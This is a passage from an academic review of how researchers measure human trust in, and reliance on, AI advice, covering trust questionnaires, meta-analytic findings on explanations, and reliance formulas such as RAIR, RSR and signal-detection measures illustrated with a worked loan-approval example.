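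The timing of the advice also mattered. In a similar study, students saw the aid's advice before they answered. They made errors on 27% of the photographs the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted as more misuse than disuse. The comparison between the two studies is indirect, because one measured answers to each photograph and the other measured a single choice about payment. Still, the pattern matches the face-matching experiment on delayed advice.

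Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that trusting an AI is only one way to deal with uncertainty. People can also follow a rule, take a small step first, wait for more information or ask someone with more experience. A junior doctor on a night shift who has none of these options may follow an AI's advice despite doubting it, because doing nothing would be worse. If the advice is wrong, an observer would see over-reliance, even though she never trusted the AI much.

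Even the grounding of the Royal Majesty, a standard example of overtrust, had several causes. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation alongside poor training, faults in the design of the navigation system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on warning signs. The shipping line had not bought the training that the manufacturer offered, which comes close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. When the second officer could not find an expected buoy, he told the captain he had seen it. Later he took no action when lookouts reported a flashing red light and then blue and white water ahead. Trust in the display might explain why he ignored the lookouts, but it hardly explains his false report to the captain.

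To show that too much trust caused an instance of misuse, researchers therefore have to measure trust separately from reliance and rule out these other causes. They also need to know how accurate the system is, and Benk and Sokol argue that this is impossible to know for many real decisions. Researchers can check whether a scan shows a tumour, but whether a treatment is worth its side effects depends on what the patient wants, which may change as she talks it over, so there is no fixed accuracy for her trust to match. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a goal for well-defined problems but object to applying it to every decision people make with AI.

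## Trust questionnaires and what they capture

People filling in a trust questionnaire rate how far they agree with a series of statements about a system, and their average rating is their trust score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Many researchers write their own questionnaires, and few check that they work. In the papers that Mangold and colleagues reviewed, only four of the 28 trust questionnaires had been even partly validated.

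Three established scales come up most often in advice to XAI researchers:

| Scale | Items | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between People and Automation (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) | 12: seven on trust, five on distrust | "I am confident in the system"; "The system is deceptive" |
| Human-computer trust scale (Madsen and Gregor, 2000) | 25, in five groups of five | "It is easy to follow what the system does" |
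| Trust scale for explainable AI (Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) | 8 | "The outputs of the tool are very predictable" |

Researchers often reword questionnaire items, for instance by replacing "system" with "AI". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications make such changes. Even a small change can affect what an item measures, so researchers should test a reworded scale again, but they rarely do.

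### Whether distrust is just low trust

Jian and colleagues' trust scale is by far the most used in research on people and AI. Respondents rate each of its 12 items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). When its designers first tested it, trust and distrust were almost perfectly negatively correlated (−0.95 to −0.96), so they treated the two as opposite ends of one attitude. Some researchers therefore reverse the distrust items, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all the items into a single trust score. Others report trust and distrust separately.

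Scharowski and colleagues tested which method the answers support. They showed 1,485 people in the US two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One AI worked well and the other failed badly, with either the car seeming not to slow down for a pedestrian or the chatbot claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in the scale.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying attitudes are needed to explain how people's answers vary together. A single attitude did not explain the answers well enough, since a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06 was 0.157. With separate attitudes for trust and distrust, it fell to 0.103, which is still too high, although two other measures of fit reached the accepted levels. Spain and colleagues had found the same split in 2008 with automation. Based on this evidence, *Trust,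 distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes trust and distrust as separate but related.

Combining trust and distrust items into a single score can hide very different experiences. Suppose one person has never used a chatbot and has little reason to trust or distrust it. She averages 2 on the trust items and 1.8 on the distrust items. Another person has used it for months, likes its poems and has caught it inventing references. He averages 5 on trust and 6 on distrust. If a researcher reverses the distrust items and averages all 12, both people score 3.75, even though she needs to find out what the chatbot can do and he needs it to stop inventing references.

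However, the split may be partly an effect of wording. All five distrust items are negative statements and all seven trust items are positive, and people may answer the two kinds differently whatever the subject. *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) points out that the System Usability Scale, a common questionnaire about ease of use, also splits into positive and negative items. Two specialists on that scale advised researchers to keep treating it as a single measure because nothing in usability theory supports dividing it.

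Scharowski and colleagues reply that theory supports a distinction between trust and distrust, since people can have reasons for both at once. They also found that the two relate differently to emotion. In an earlier version of *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), positive feelings correlated at 0.40 with trust but only −0.14 with distrust, while negative feelings were more closely related to distrust. But the wording of the items could produce the same pattern, because people may give similar ratings to items with a similar tone. Reporting two scores is still safer, because readers cannot recover them from a single average.

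The two versions of the paper differ on which items to use. In 2024, Scharowski and colleagues recommended dropping "I am wary of the AI", which was related about equally to trust and distrust, and "I am familiar with the AI", which had little in common with the other items; people can be familiar with a system they don't trust. The 2025 version keeps all 12 items. Studies that follow different versions will therefore get slightly different scores from the same answers.

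The validation also used very obvious failures. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it got basic facts wrong. An explanation usually changes people's experience of a system much less than such failures do, and the study does not show whether the scale can detect the smaller differences.

### Two scales with no distrust score

Madsen and Gregor's five groups of items cover reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment, and none of them measures distrust. The scale also counts understanding as part of trust, which is a particular problem for XAI studies. An explanation that makes a system easier to follow can raise the total score even if people trust the system no more than before. Researchers who use this scale should report the groups separately. Mangold and colleagues recommend using the understandability items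 on their own to measure how well people feel they understand a system.

Hoffman and colleagues built their scale from items in earlier questionnaires, including Jian's. Respondents rate its eight statements from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). The researcher reverses the score on the only negative item, which is about being wary, and then averages all eight. Perrig and colleagues validated the scale and got good results after removing one item.

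Scharowski and colleagues tested all eight items of Hoffman's scale with the same videos and found that a single attitude explained the answers well. The scores correlated at 0.93 with Jian's trust items, so the two scales measure nearly the same thing. The main difference is that Hoffman's scale has no distrust score, so a low result may come from bad experiences or from no experience at all.

### What ratings show about explanations

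In the largest attempt to pool the evidence, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. This is weak by the thresholds they use, although the abstract calls it moderate. Differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

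The narrow interval describes only the average correlation, and the studies differed a great deal. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The true correlation in a new study of this kind could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, based on the spread they report.

One reason for the spread may be that experiments and surveys use "explainability" differently. Experiments compare people who saw an explanation with people who didn't, while surveys ask people how explainable they think a system is, and those who already like the system may rate it highly on everything. Two studies from 2026, too recent for the pooled analysis, had very different results. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found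 a correlation of 0.53 between perceived explainability and trust. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, randomly assigned 208 people to different explanations or none and found no difference in trust.

Of the 90 studies, 60 measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Their topics ranged from interface design to data governance.

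Across a very mixed literature, explainability and trust therefore tend to go together, but only weakly and inconsistently. The pooled correlation cannot predict how adding a heat map to a particular diagnostic system will affect doctors' trust.

### Whether ratings predict behaviour

Warren and colleagues also compared people's trust ratings with their decisions. Participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict on whether it was true and a figure for the AI's certainty. The AI was wrong on half the claims. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, and all could open two documents containing the evidence the AI had used. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. After the last claim, they filled in a trust questionnaire.

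People who trusted the AI more followed its verdicts more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Sun's (2026) PhD thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this study with the same figures, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

The 18% is a rough figure. Eight yes-or-no decisions are a noisy measure of how much someone tends to rely on an AI, so the true link may be stronger. On the other hand, the questionnaire covered people's intentions as well as their beliefs, and people who intend to rely on a system will naturally tend to do so, which may make the link look stronger than it is. Participants also gave their ratings at the end, so using the AI may have raised their trust, rather than trust leading them to rely on it.

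The study's own figures also conflict. Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation between trust and reliance overall, but negative correlations within each of the three explanation groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These correlations cannot all be right if the groups hardly differed in trust or reliance, as the other results indicate. The overall correlation matches the regression reported with it, so the mistake is probably in the group figures. But even with their signs reversed, all three would be weaker than the overall correlation, so the strength of the link is uncertain.

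The correlation is between trust and how often participants followed the AI, whether or not it was right. They used 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Participants who trusted the AI more and followed it more may have accepted more good advice, more bad advice, or both.

Rehman found a similar correlation of 0.42 between trust and reliance, although participants reported both in the same questionnaire. Answers given in one sitting tend to correlate more strongly than an attitude and a separately observed action. The correlation was still only moderate, which suggests that people themselves distinguish between trusting an AI and relying on it.

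Interviews give some idea of why people use a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They knew that AI made mistakes but used it because it was always available and would not judge them. One called it "terrible at math" but the only option at 2 a.m., and another said, "I use it way more than I probably should."

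A sample of eight students is too small to show how common this is, and Pal and colleagues recorded only the students' own accounts of their habits. Reliance also has a broader meaning here than in the fact-checking study. A student who asks an AI a question may still check the answer before using it, so it can be sensible to use AI often while trusting it little. Still, the interviews show that a researcher who saw only how often these students used AI would probably overestimate how much they trusted it.

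### Why a higher rating is not in itself a good result

If an AI is bad, a good explanation should lower people's trust in it. Following Jacovi and colleagues, Scharowski and colleagues therefore describe the aim of XAI as increasing trust in trustworthy AI or distrust in untrustworthy AI. A trust score alone cannot show whether an explanation has done either.

Explanations can help people tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one and still lower the average trust rating. Suppose that without explanations, both AIs get an average rating of 5 out of 7. With explanations, the reliable one gets 6 and the unreliable one 3. The average across both AIs has fallen from 5 to 4.5, so a researcher who looked only at that number would conclude that the explanations had failed.

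*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) had participants review loan applications with two AIs, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65% accurate. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones, which Sunny presents as a benefit. The design allowed a comparison of trust in the two AIs, but the paper reports only one average for each type of explanation, covering both, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise went to the less accurate AI. Sunny also observed that people were more accepting of the less accurate AI when they could follow or question its reasoning. With only 15 participants in four groups, the study is not firm evidence about explanations, but it shows how a rise in trust could mean that people are trusting an AI they should doubt.

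The wording of some items adds to the problem. For example, Sunny adapted the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time" from Hoffman's scale. Anyone who knew that the better AI was wrong on one case in ten should have disagreed with it. The highest possible score on this scale therefore indicates overtrust in almost any real system.

### Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated

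Calibration matters more than the level of trust, and Rehman asked participants about it directly. Participants thought of one AI system they had used and rated whether their trust in it matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also felt that their trust was better calibrated, with a correlation of 0.63.

That result would be strange if the questions measured real calibration, because people who trust a system too much are badly calibrated by definition. Rehman accepts that people who trust a system may feel confident in their trust even when it is excessive. The survey cannot test this because Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed or record which type of system each person had chosen. One of the three statements, "I rely on the system appropriately", also overlaps with the questions about reliance.

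Researchers cannot measure the calibration of trust from the user alone, because it also depends on how accurate the system is. Two users might both rate their trust at 90 out of 100 and strongly agree that it matches how well their system works. If one system is right 92% of the time and the other 60%, only the first user is well calibrated, even though both gave the same answers.

Even when a system's accuracy is known, most trust ratings cannot be compared directly with it because they have no natural unit. A score of 5 out of 7 does not mean that someone expects the AI to be right five times out of seven. Researchers can instead ask people how many of the AI's next ten answers they expect to be correct, then compare the estimate with the actual number. This measures only people's beliefs about accuracy, a narrower concept than trust.

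### What ratings add to decisions

People can follow an AI without trusting it, so Scharowski and colleagues argue that a study that measures only reliance does not measure trust. In the experiment with radiologists, for example, the radiologists thought less of advice labelled as coming from AI, but this showed only in the opinions they gave.

Trust ratings can also be related to how people reach a decision. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants who trusted the AI less more often said they had based their decisions on the evidence (a correlation of −0.29), while those who trusted it more often cited its explanations (0.26). These correlations are weak, but they concern people's reasons for a decision, which the final choice doesn't show. Two people may both accept a correct verdict from the AI, one after checking the documents and the other after reading only the AI's reasons. If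 the AI had been wrong, the first would have had a better chance of noticing.

Another reason to keep trust ratings is that a low score may be an early warning that people would stop using the AI. Most experiments cannot show this directly because everyone has to work with the AI until the end. Separate scores for trust and distrust may also help a developer decide whether users need more information or a better system. However, the students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed used an AI they distrusted because the alternatives were worse for them. Ratings may therefore better predict what people would do if they had another good option than what they will do without one. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to test this, which none of these studies did.

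## Measuring reliance from people's decisions

Researchers measure reliance by comparing people's answers with the AI's advice, rather than by asking people how they feel about the system. They must choose among many formulas. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which Raees and Papangelis published in April 2026, reviews 22 experiments that tested whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final answers, 13 reported over-reliance, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. These measures can conflict even when researchers calculate them from the same decisions.

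### The formulas, worked through on 100 loan cases

Suppose a loan officer approves or rejects 100 applications. After each decision, she sees an AI's advice and can change her decision. Her first decision and the advice are both right in 60 cases. Only she is right in 10, only the AI is right in 20, and neither is right in 10. Alone, she would get 70 right and the AI would get 80.

Without an explanation, she accepts the AI's correct advice in 12 of the 20 cases she had got wrong, and rejects its wrong advice in 7 of the 10 cases where only she was right. With an explanation, she accepts correct advice in 17 of the 20 cases and rejects wrong advice in 4 of the 10. She keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

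| Measure | Formula | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all cases | 79% | 81% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases | 85% | 93% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 15 of 30 (50%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 19 of 30 (63%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
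| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 13 of 20 (65%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 8 of 80 (10%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong first answers corrected by right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 17 of 20 (0.85) |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 7 of 10 (0.70) | 4 of 10 (0.40) |

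A researcher would conclude that the explanation helped if they reported accuracy, under-reliance or RAIR, but that it did harm if they reported over-reliance or RSR. The agreement and switch fractions show only that the officer followed the AI more often, because they don't measure whether the advice was right.

Weight of advice measures reliance when answers are numerical. It divides the change in a person's answer by the gap between their first answer and the advice: |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|. If the officer would lend $10,000, the AI suggests $20,000 and she settles on $14,000, the weight is 4,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it fully. Like the switch fraction, the measure shows how far people moved but not whether they should have. It is undefined when the first answer equals the advice.

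Two formulas in the appendix by Raees and Papangelis contain errors. The formula for weight of advice swaps the numerator and denominator, and the formula for RSR has the same sum in both, so the result would always be 1.

Over-reliance needs particular care because researchers divide by different totals. In the table, the total is all 20 pieces of wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis count only the right answers the officer gave up and divide by all 30 disagreements, which gives 10% without the explanation and 20% with it. A third option is to subtract RSR from 1, which gives 30% and 60%. All three methods show over-reliance rising with the explanation, but readers can't compare a 65% from one paper with a 10% from another unless they know what each researcher divided by.

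### Three views of the same answers

A person's first answer, the advice they receive and their final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis compare how three views of reliance label these combinations. The fourth column adds the number of loan cases, first without the explanation and then with it.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Loan cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
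|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10, 10 | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0, 0 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8, 3 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12, 17 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
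| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3, 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7, 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0, 0 | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 60, 60 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view, which counts a wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, regardless of the participant's first answer.

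Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, objected that this mixes up cases where wrong advice changes a right answer with cases where it matches a mistake the person had already made. In the loan example, the officer accepts 13 pieces of wrong advice without the explanation, but she had already given the same wrong answer in ten of those cases and changes a right answer in only three. The appropriateness view proposed by Schemmer and colleagues therefore excludes every case in which the AI's advice matched the person's first answer, and calculates RAIR and RSR from the rest. Another ten of the 22 studies adopted this view.

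Because RAIR and RSR leave those cases out, they miss any effect that the AI's advice or explanations have on them. If the AI had disagreed with the officer, or said nothing, she might have looked again at some of the ten applications they both got wrong. A good explanation might also expose a shared mistake, for example by showing that the AI had misread the applicant's income. If that led her to correct three of the ten, her accuracy would rise by three points, but RAIR and RSR would not change. Schemmer and colleagues accept that such cases matter for performance, but regard them as collaboration rather than reliance.

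Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view in 2023, and two of the 22 studies used it. It classifies the AI's influence on the final decision as good or bad. Its labels can confuse readers because "beneficial over-reliance" means fixing a mistake by following correct advice, which is the desired behavior under the other views.

The dominance view uses odds ratios instead of proportions. Its measure of automation bias compares the odds that someone gives up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds that they keep it. Without the explanation, the officer gave up 3 right answers in 100 cases and kept 7, so the ratio is (3 ÷ 97) ÷ (7 ÷ 93), or 0.41. With the explanation, the officer gave up 6 and kept 4, so the ratio is (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (4 ÷ 96), or 1.53. A value above 1 means that people with a right answer gave it up for the AI's wrong advice more often than they kept it. Casolin, Salim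 and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that this measures the same effect as RSR, with a ratio of 1 corresponding to an RSR of 0.5. They preferred RAIR and RSR because proportions are easier to read, which seems right.

### Following more advice or judging it better

An explanation can change reliance by helping people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, or by making them more willing to accept any AI advice. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these effects. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to AI advice by counting accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Among cases where the person and the AI disagree, the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR.

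*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for the related task of checking AI-assisted work for errors. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Bias towards accepting or rejecting, written c, is −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

Without an explanation, the loan officer's hit rate is 0.60 and her false-alarm rate is 0.30, so d′ is 0.78. With the explanation, the rates rise to 0.85 and 0.60, but d′ is still 0.78, so her ability to tell right advice from wrong is unchanged. She has become more willing to accept advice, and c falls from 0.14 (slightly reluctant to accept it) to −0.64 (strongly inclined to).

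Her accuracy still rises because the AI is right more often than she is. The number of cases she finally gets right is the 60 that both got right, plus 20 times RAIR, plus 10 times RSR. If instead only the officer were right in 20 cases and only the AI in 10, the explanation would lower her accuracy from 80% to 76.5% with the same RAIR and RSR. An explanation that only persuades will therefore look helpful when the AI is more accurate than the participants and harmful when it is less accurate.

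The formula in *Beyond AI advice* works the same way but estimates how often the officer and the AI are both right by multiplying their accuracies. That would give 56 loan cases instead of 60, because it assumes that the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Researchers who have the first answers can count these cases instead of estimating them.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The officer's reliance did not meet that standard without the explanation, when she got 79 right against the AI's 80, but it did with the explanation, when she got 81. Yet with the explanation she also began accepting most of the wrong advice that contradicted her. Schemmer and colleagues say other tasks may call for other targets, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) judges reliance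 by expected payoff instead.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes the related point that RAIR and RSR describe how a person used the AI but not whether the work was still good when the AI failed. Of the 20 loan cases in which the AI is wrong, the officer would get 10 right on her own, but she gets 7 right with the advice and 4 with the advice and explanation. In a job where people worry most about the AI's failures, that fall from 50% to 20% may be the most useful figure.

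### Experiments that recorded a first answer

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants classified each of 16 reviews, saw the AI's prediction and could then change their answer. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the prediction. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half.

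RAIR was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with them, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). RSR changed little, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that the explanations had reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more. They also took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

That RSR looks less impressive alongside the hit and false-alarm rates. When participants without explanations disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time if it was right and 28.1% of the time if it was wrong. They could barely tell right advice from wrong, and resisted wrong advice mainly because they resisted most advice. With explanations, the gap between the two rates grew from 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points, which hints at better judgement. But the researchers tested the two rates separately and not the gap,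 so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

Accuracy fell by 1.6 points after plain advice and rose by 2.5 points after advice with explanations, a significant difference. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so the trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this difference.

Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to name the species of bird in 12 photographs, with reference pictures to help, and then showed them an AI's advice, which was right on seven. To compare explanation types, they showed each participant the advice alone, with a heat map, with two similar photographs from the AI's training data, or with heat maps on those two photographs.

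| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Feature-based | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Example-based | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Combined | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar photographs corrected more of their mistakes than people who saw only a heat map, but they also abandoned more correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The 95% interval for that loss is 1.0 to 24.6 points. Casolin and colleagues describe the higher RAIR as more appropriate reliance on the AI and the lower RSR as less appropriate reliance on oneself. The two changes closely resemble the loan officer's, and final accuracy was no higher than without an explanation.

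Casolin and colleagues also changed how they averaged the results. The original formulas pool everyone's decisions, so people who make more initial mistakes have more influence on RAIR. Suppose Ann makes one initial mistake and then rejects the correct advice, while Ben makes one and accepts it. The pooled RAIR is 1 in 2, or 50%. If Ben makes two mistakes and accepts the advice both times, the pooled RAIR rises to 2 in 3, or 67%, although neither person's willingness to take advice has changed. Calculating RAIR for each person and then averaging gives 50% in both cases.

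That solution creates a smaller problem, because someone who never disagrees with the AI has no cases to count and their RAIR is 0 divided by 0. Casolin and colleagues set such scores to 50%, which barely changes a group average near 50% but would pull down one as high as 88.8%. Each person's scores also rested on very few photographs, since the AI was wrong on only five, and they varied widely within every group (the standard deviations ran from 24 to 37 points). Comparing explanation types by these averages therefore requires a large sample.

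### Experiments that showed the advice from the start

In one-step experiments, participants do not give an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so researchers cannot calculate RAIR or RSR. They can still compare how often participants agree with right and wrong advice.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured reliance from the decisions of 308 people in the US. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers attributed to an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had prepared the text with ChatGPT in mid-2024.

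The last two columns of the table show the accuracy these agreement rates would produce if the AI were right on 50% of questions, as in the experiment, or on 90%. The 90% figures are projections that assume people would agree with a more accurate AI at the same rates.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Accuracy, AI 50% right | Accuracy, AI 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
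| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources were the only addition that increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But sources alone would not be the best choice if the AI were right 90% of the time, because adding an explanation leads people to accept more right answers. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of the sources in every product. Participants opened them in only about a quarter of cases.

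Contradictions within an explanation also make people more cautious. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. One explanation, for example, said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. The contradictions arose by chance in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

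The row for answers with nothing added shows why agreement is hard to interpret. People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, which would be strange if agreement measured only the AI's influence. But the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so many people in the study probably already believed the wrong answer and the AI only confirmed it. The 78.2% is therefore not the rate at which the AI misled people. The differences between the rows are still informative, because the researchers assigned the extras at random.

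*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, published in November 2026, tested explanations from a newer model, GPT-5.1. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, which was right on 75% of the cars. Some also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, and some saw written explanations.

The paper uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of correct final decisions. This is reasonable in a yes-or-no task, because people can only be right by following correct advice or overruling wrong advice. Explanations raised this share from 61.8% to 63.9% when participants saw only the overall verdict, and from 63.1% to 66.9% when they also saw the separate verdicts. The combined effect was narrowly significant on the preregistered one-sided test.

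The gain came from people following the AI more often, not from catching its mistakes. People followed right advice 9.6 points more often with the fullest version than with the plainest, and wrong advice 8.4 points more often, which is close to what a general increase in agreement would produce. The researchers found no significant difference between how much explanations increased people's use of right advice and of wrong advice. They can't rule out a small improvement in people's ability to tell the two apart, since there were only a third as many wrong verdicts as right ones.

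Such an increase was bound to raise accuracy in this study. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. Anyone who had accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, above the best group's 66.9%. The paper cites earlier work that uses the term "blind-adherence paradox" for the fact that people can score better by following a fairly good AI without checking it.

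When the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed, displaying them made participants more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Participants followed right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, and overruled wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. They treated the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the price was reasonable.

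### How a first answer changes the result

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step protocol, at least in part. As the face-matching experiment suggested, withholding advice until people have answered can make them less likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. One reason may be anchoring, the tendency to stick to an answer one has already given. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that anchoring could explain why their participants accepted so little correct advice. People who have already thought about the case may also be better at spotting bad advice.

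*First Impressions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in online shopping. AI summaries of customer reviews swayed people most when they appeared before the reviews. When people read the reviews first, the summary often did not change their opinion. Shoppers' opinions can't be checked against a right answer, so the study does not show which order leads to better decisions. It does suggest that two-step experiments underestimate RAIR and overestimate RSR for products that show their advice straight away.

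Two-step experiments also use only part of the data they collect, because they exclude cases where the person's initial decision matched the AI's advice. An analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had 206 decisions left from 27 people, an average of fewer than eight each. Researchers must then split the remaining decisions by whether the advice was right or wrong before they can calculate RAIR and RSR.

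Schemmer and colleagues propose a compromise for products in which asking people to answer before seeing the AI's advice would be unnatural. Researchers could collect answers from people working without AI and use them to build a statistical model that predicts what each participant would have answered alone. This avoids anchoring, but the first answers are then estimates, so any error in the model carries over into RAIR and RSR.

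### When the AI is rarely wrong

Relative self-reliance (RSR) can be measured only on cases where the AI is wrong and the participant's first answer was right. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a participant who works through 50 cases will see one error on average. If each participant sees exactly one error, and people get 70% of such cases right alone, RSR can't be calculated for about three in ten participants, and everyone else scores either 0 or 1. A researcher would need about 360 trials per participant to get an average of five usable cases from each.

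A large sample makes the group average easier to estimate. If 200 participants each saw one AI error, about 140 would have a usable case, and an average RSR of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.08. But if everyone saw the same error, the result might reflect that error more than the explanation.

d′ also can't be calculated when a hit rate or false-alarm rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding a half to the number of hits and one to the number of cases, and estimating sensitivity across several tasks. The correction makes the calculation possible but adds no information. For example, if a person receives a single piece of wrong advice, their corrected false-alarm rate is 0.75 if they accepted it and 0.25 if they did not.

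Most researchers therefore show participants far more errors than the AI would normally make. The hotel review study raised the error rate from 14% to 50%. This gives usable numbers, but people who keep seeing doubtful advice may become more careful than they would be with a product that almost never fails. Lee and See describe experiments in which busy operators missed the rare failures of very reliable automation, which suggests that the difference could be large. The effect may be weaker where participants never learn the right answers, as in the used-car study, because they can notice only the errors they recognise themselves. An RSR measured this way is best for comparing explanations and is a poor guide to how many errors people would catch at work.

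### Questions without an agreed right answer

Researchers can measure over-reliance, under-reliance, RAIR and RSR only when they know which answer is right, and nobody knows that for many of the questions people now ask chatbots. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, with replies based on a questionnaire about the participant's values. One adviser recommended the option those values favoured but gave reasons the participant cared less about. Another appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

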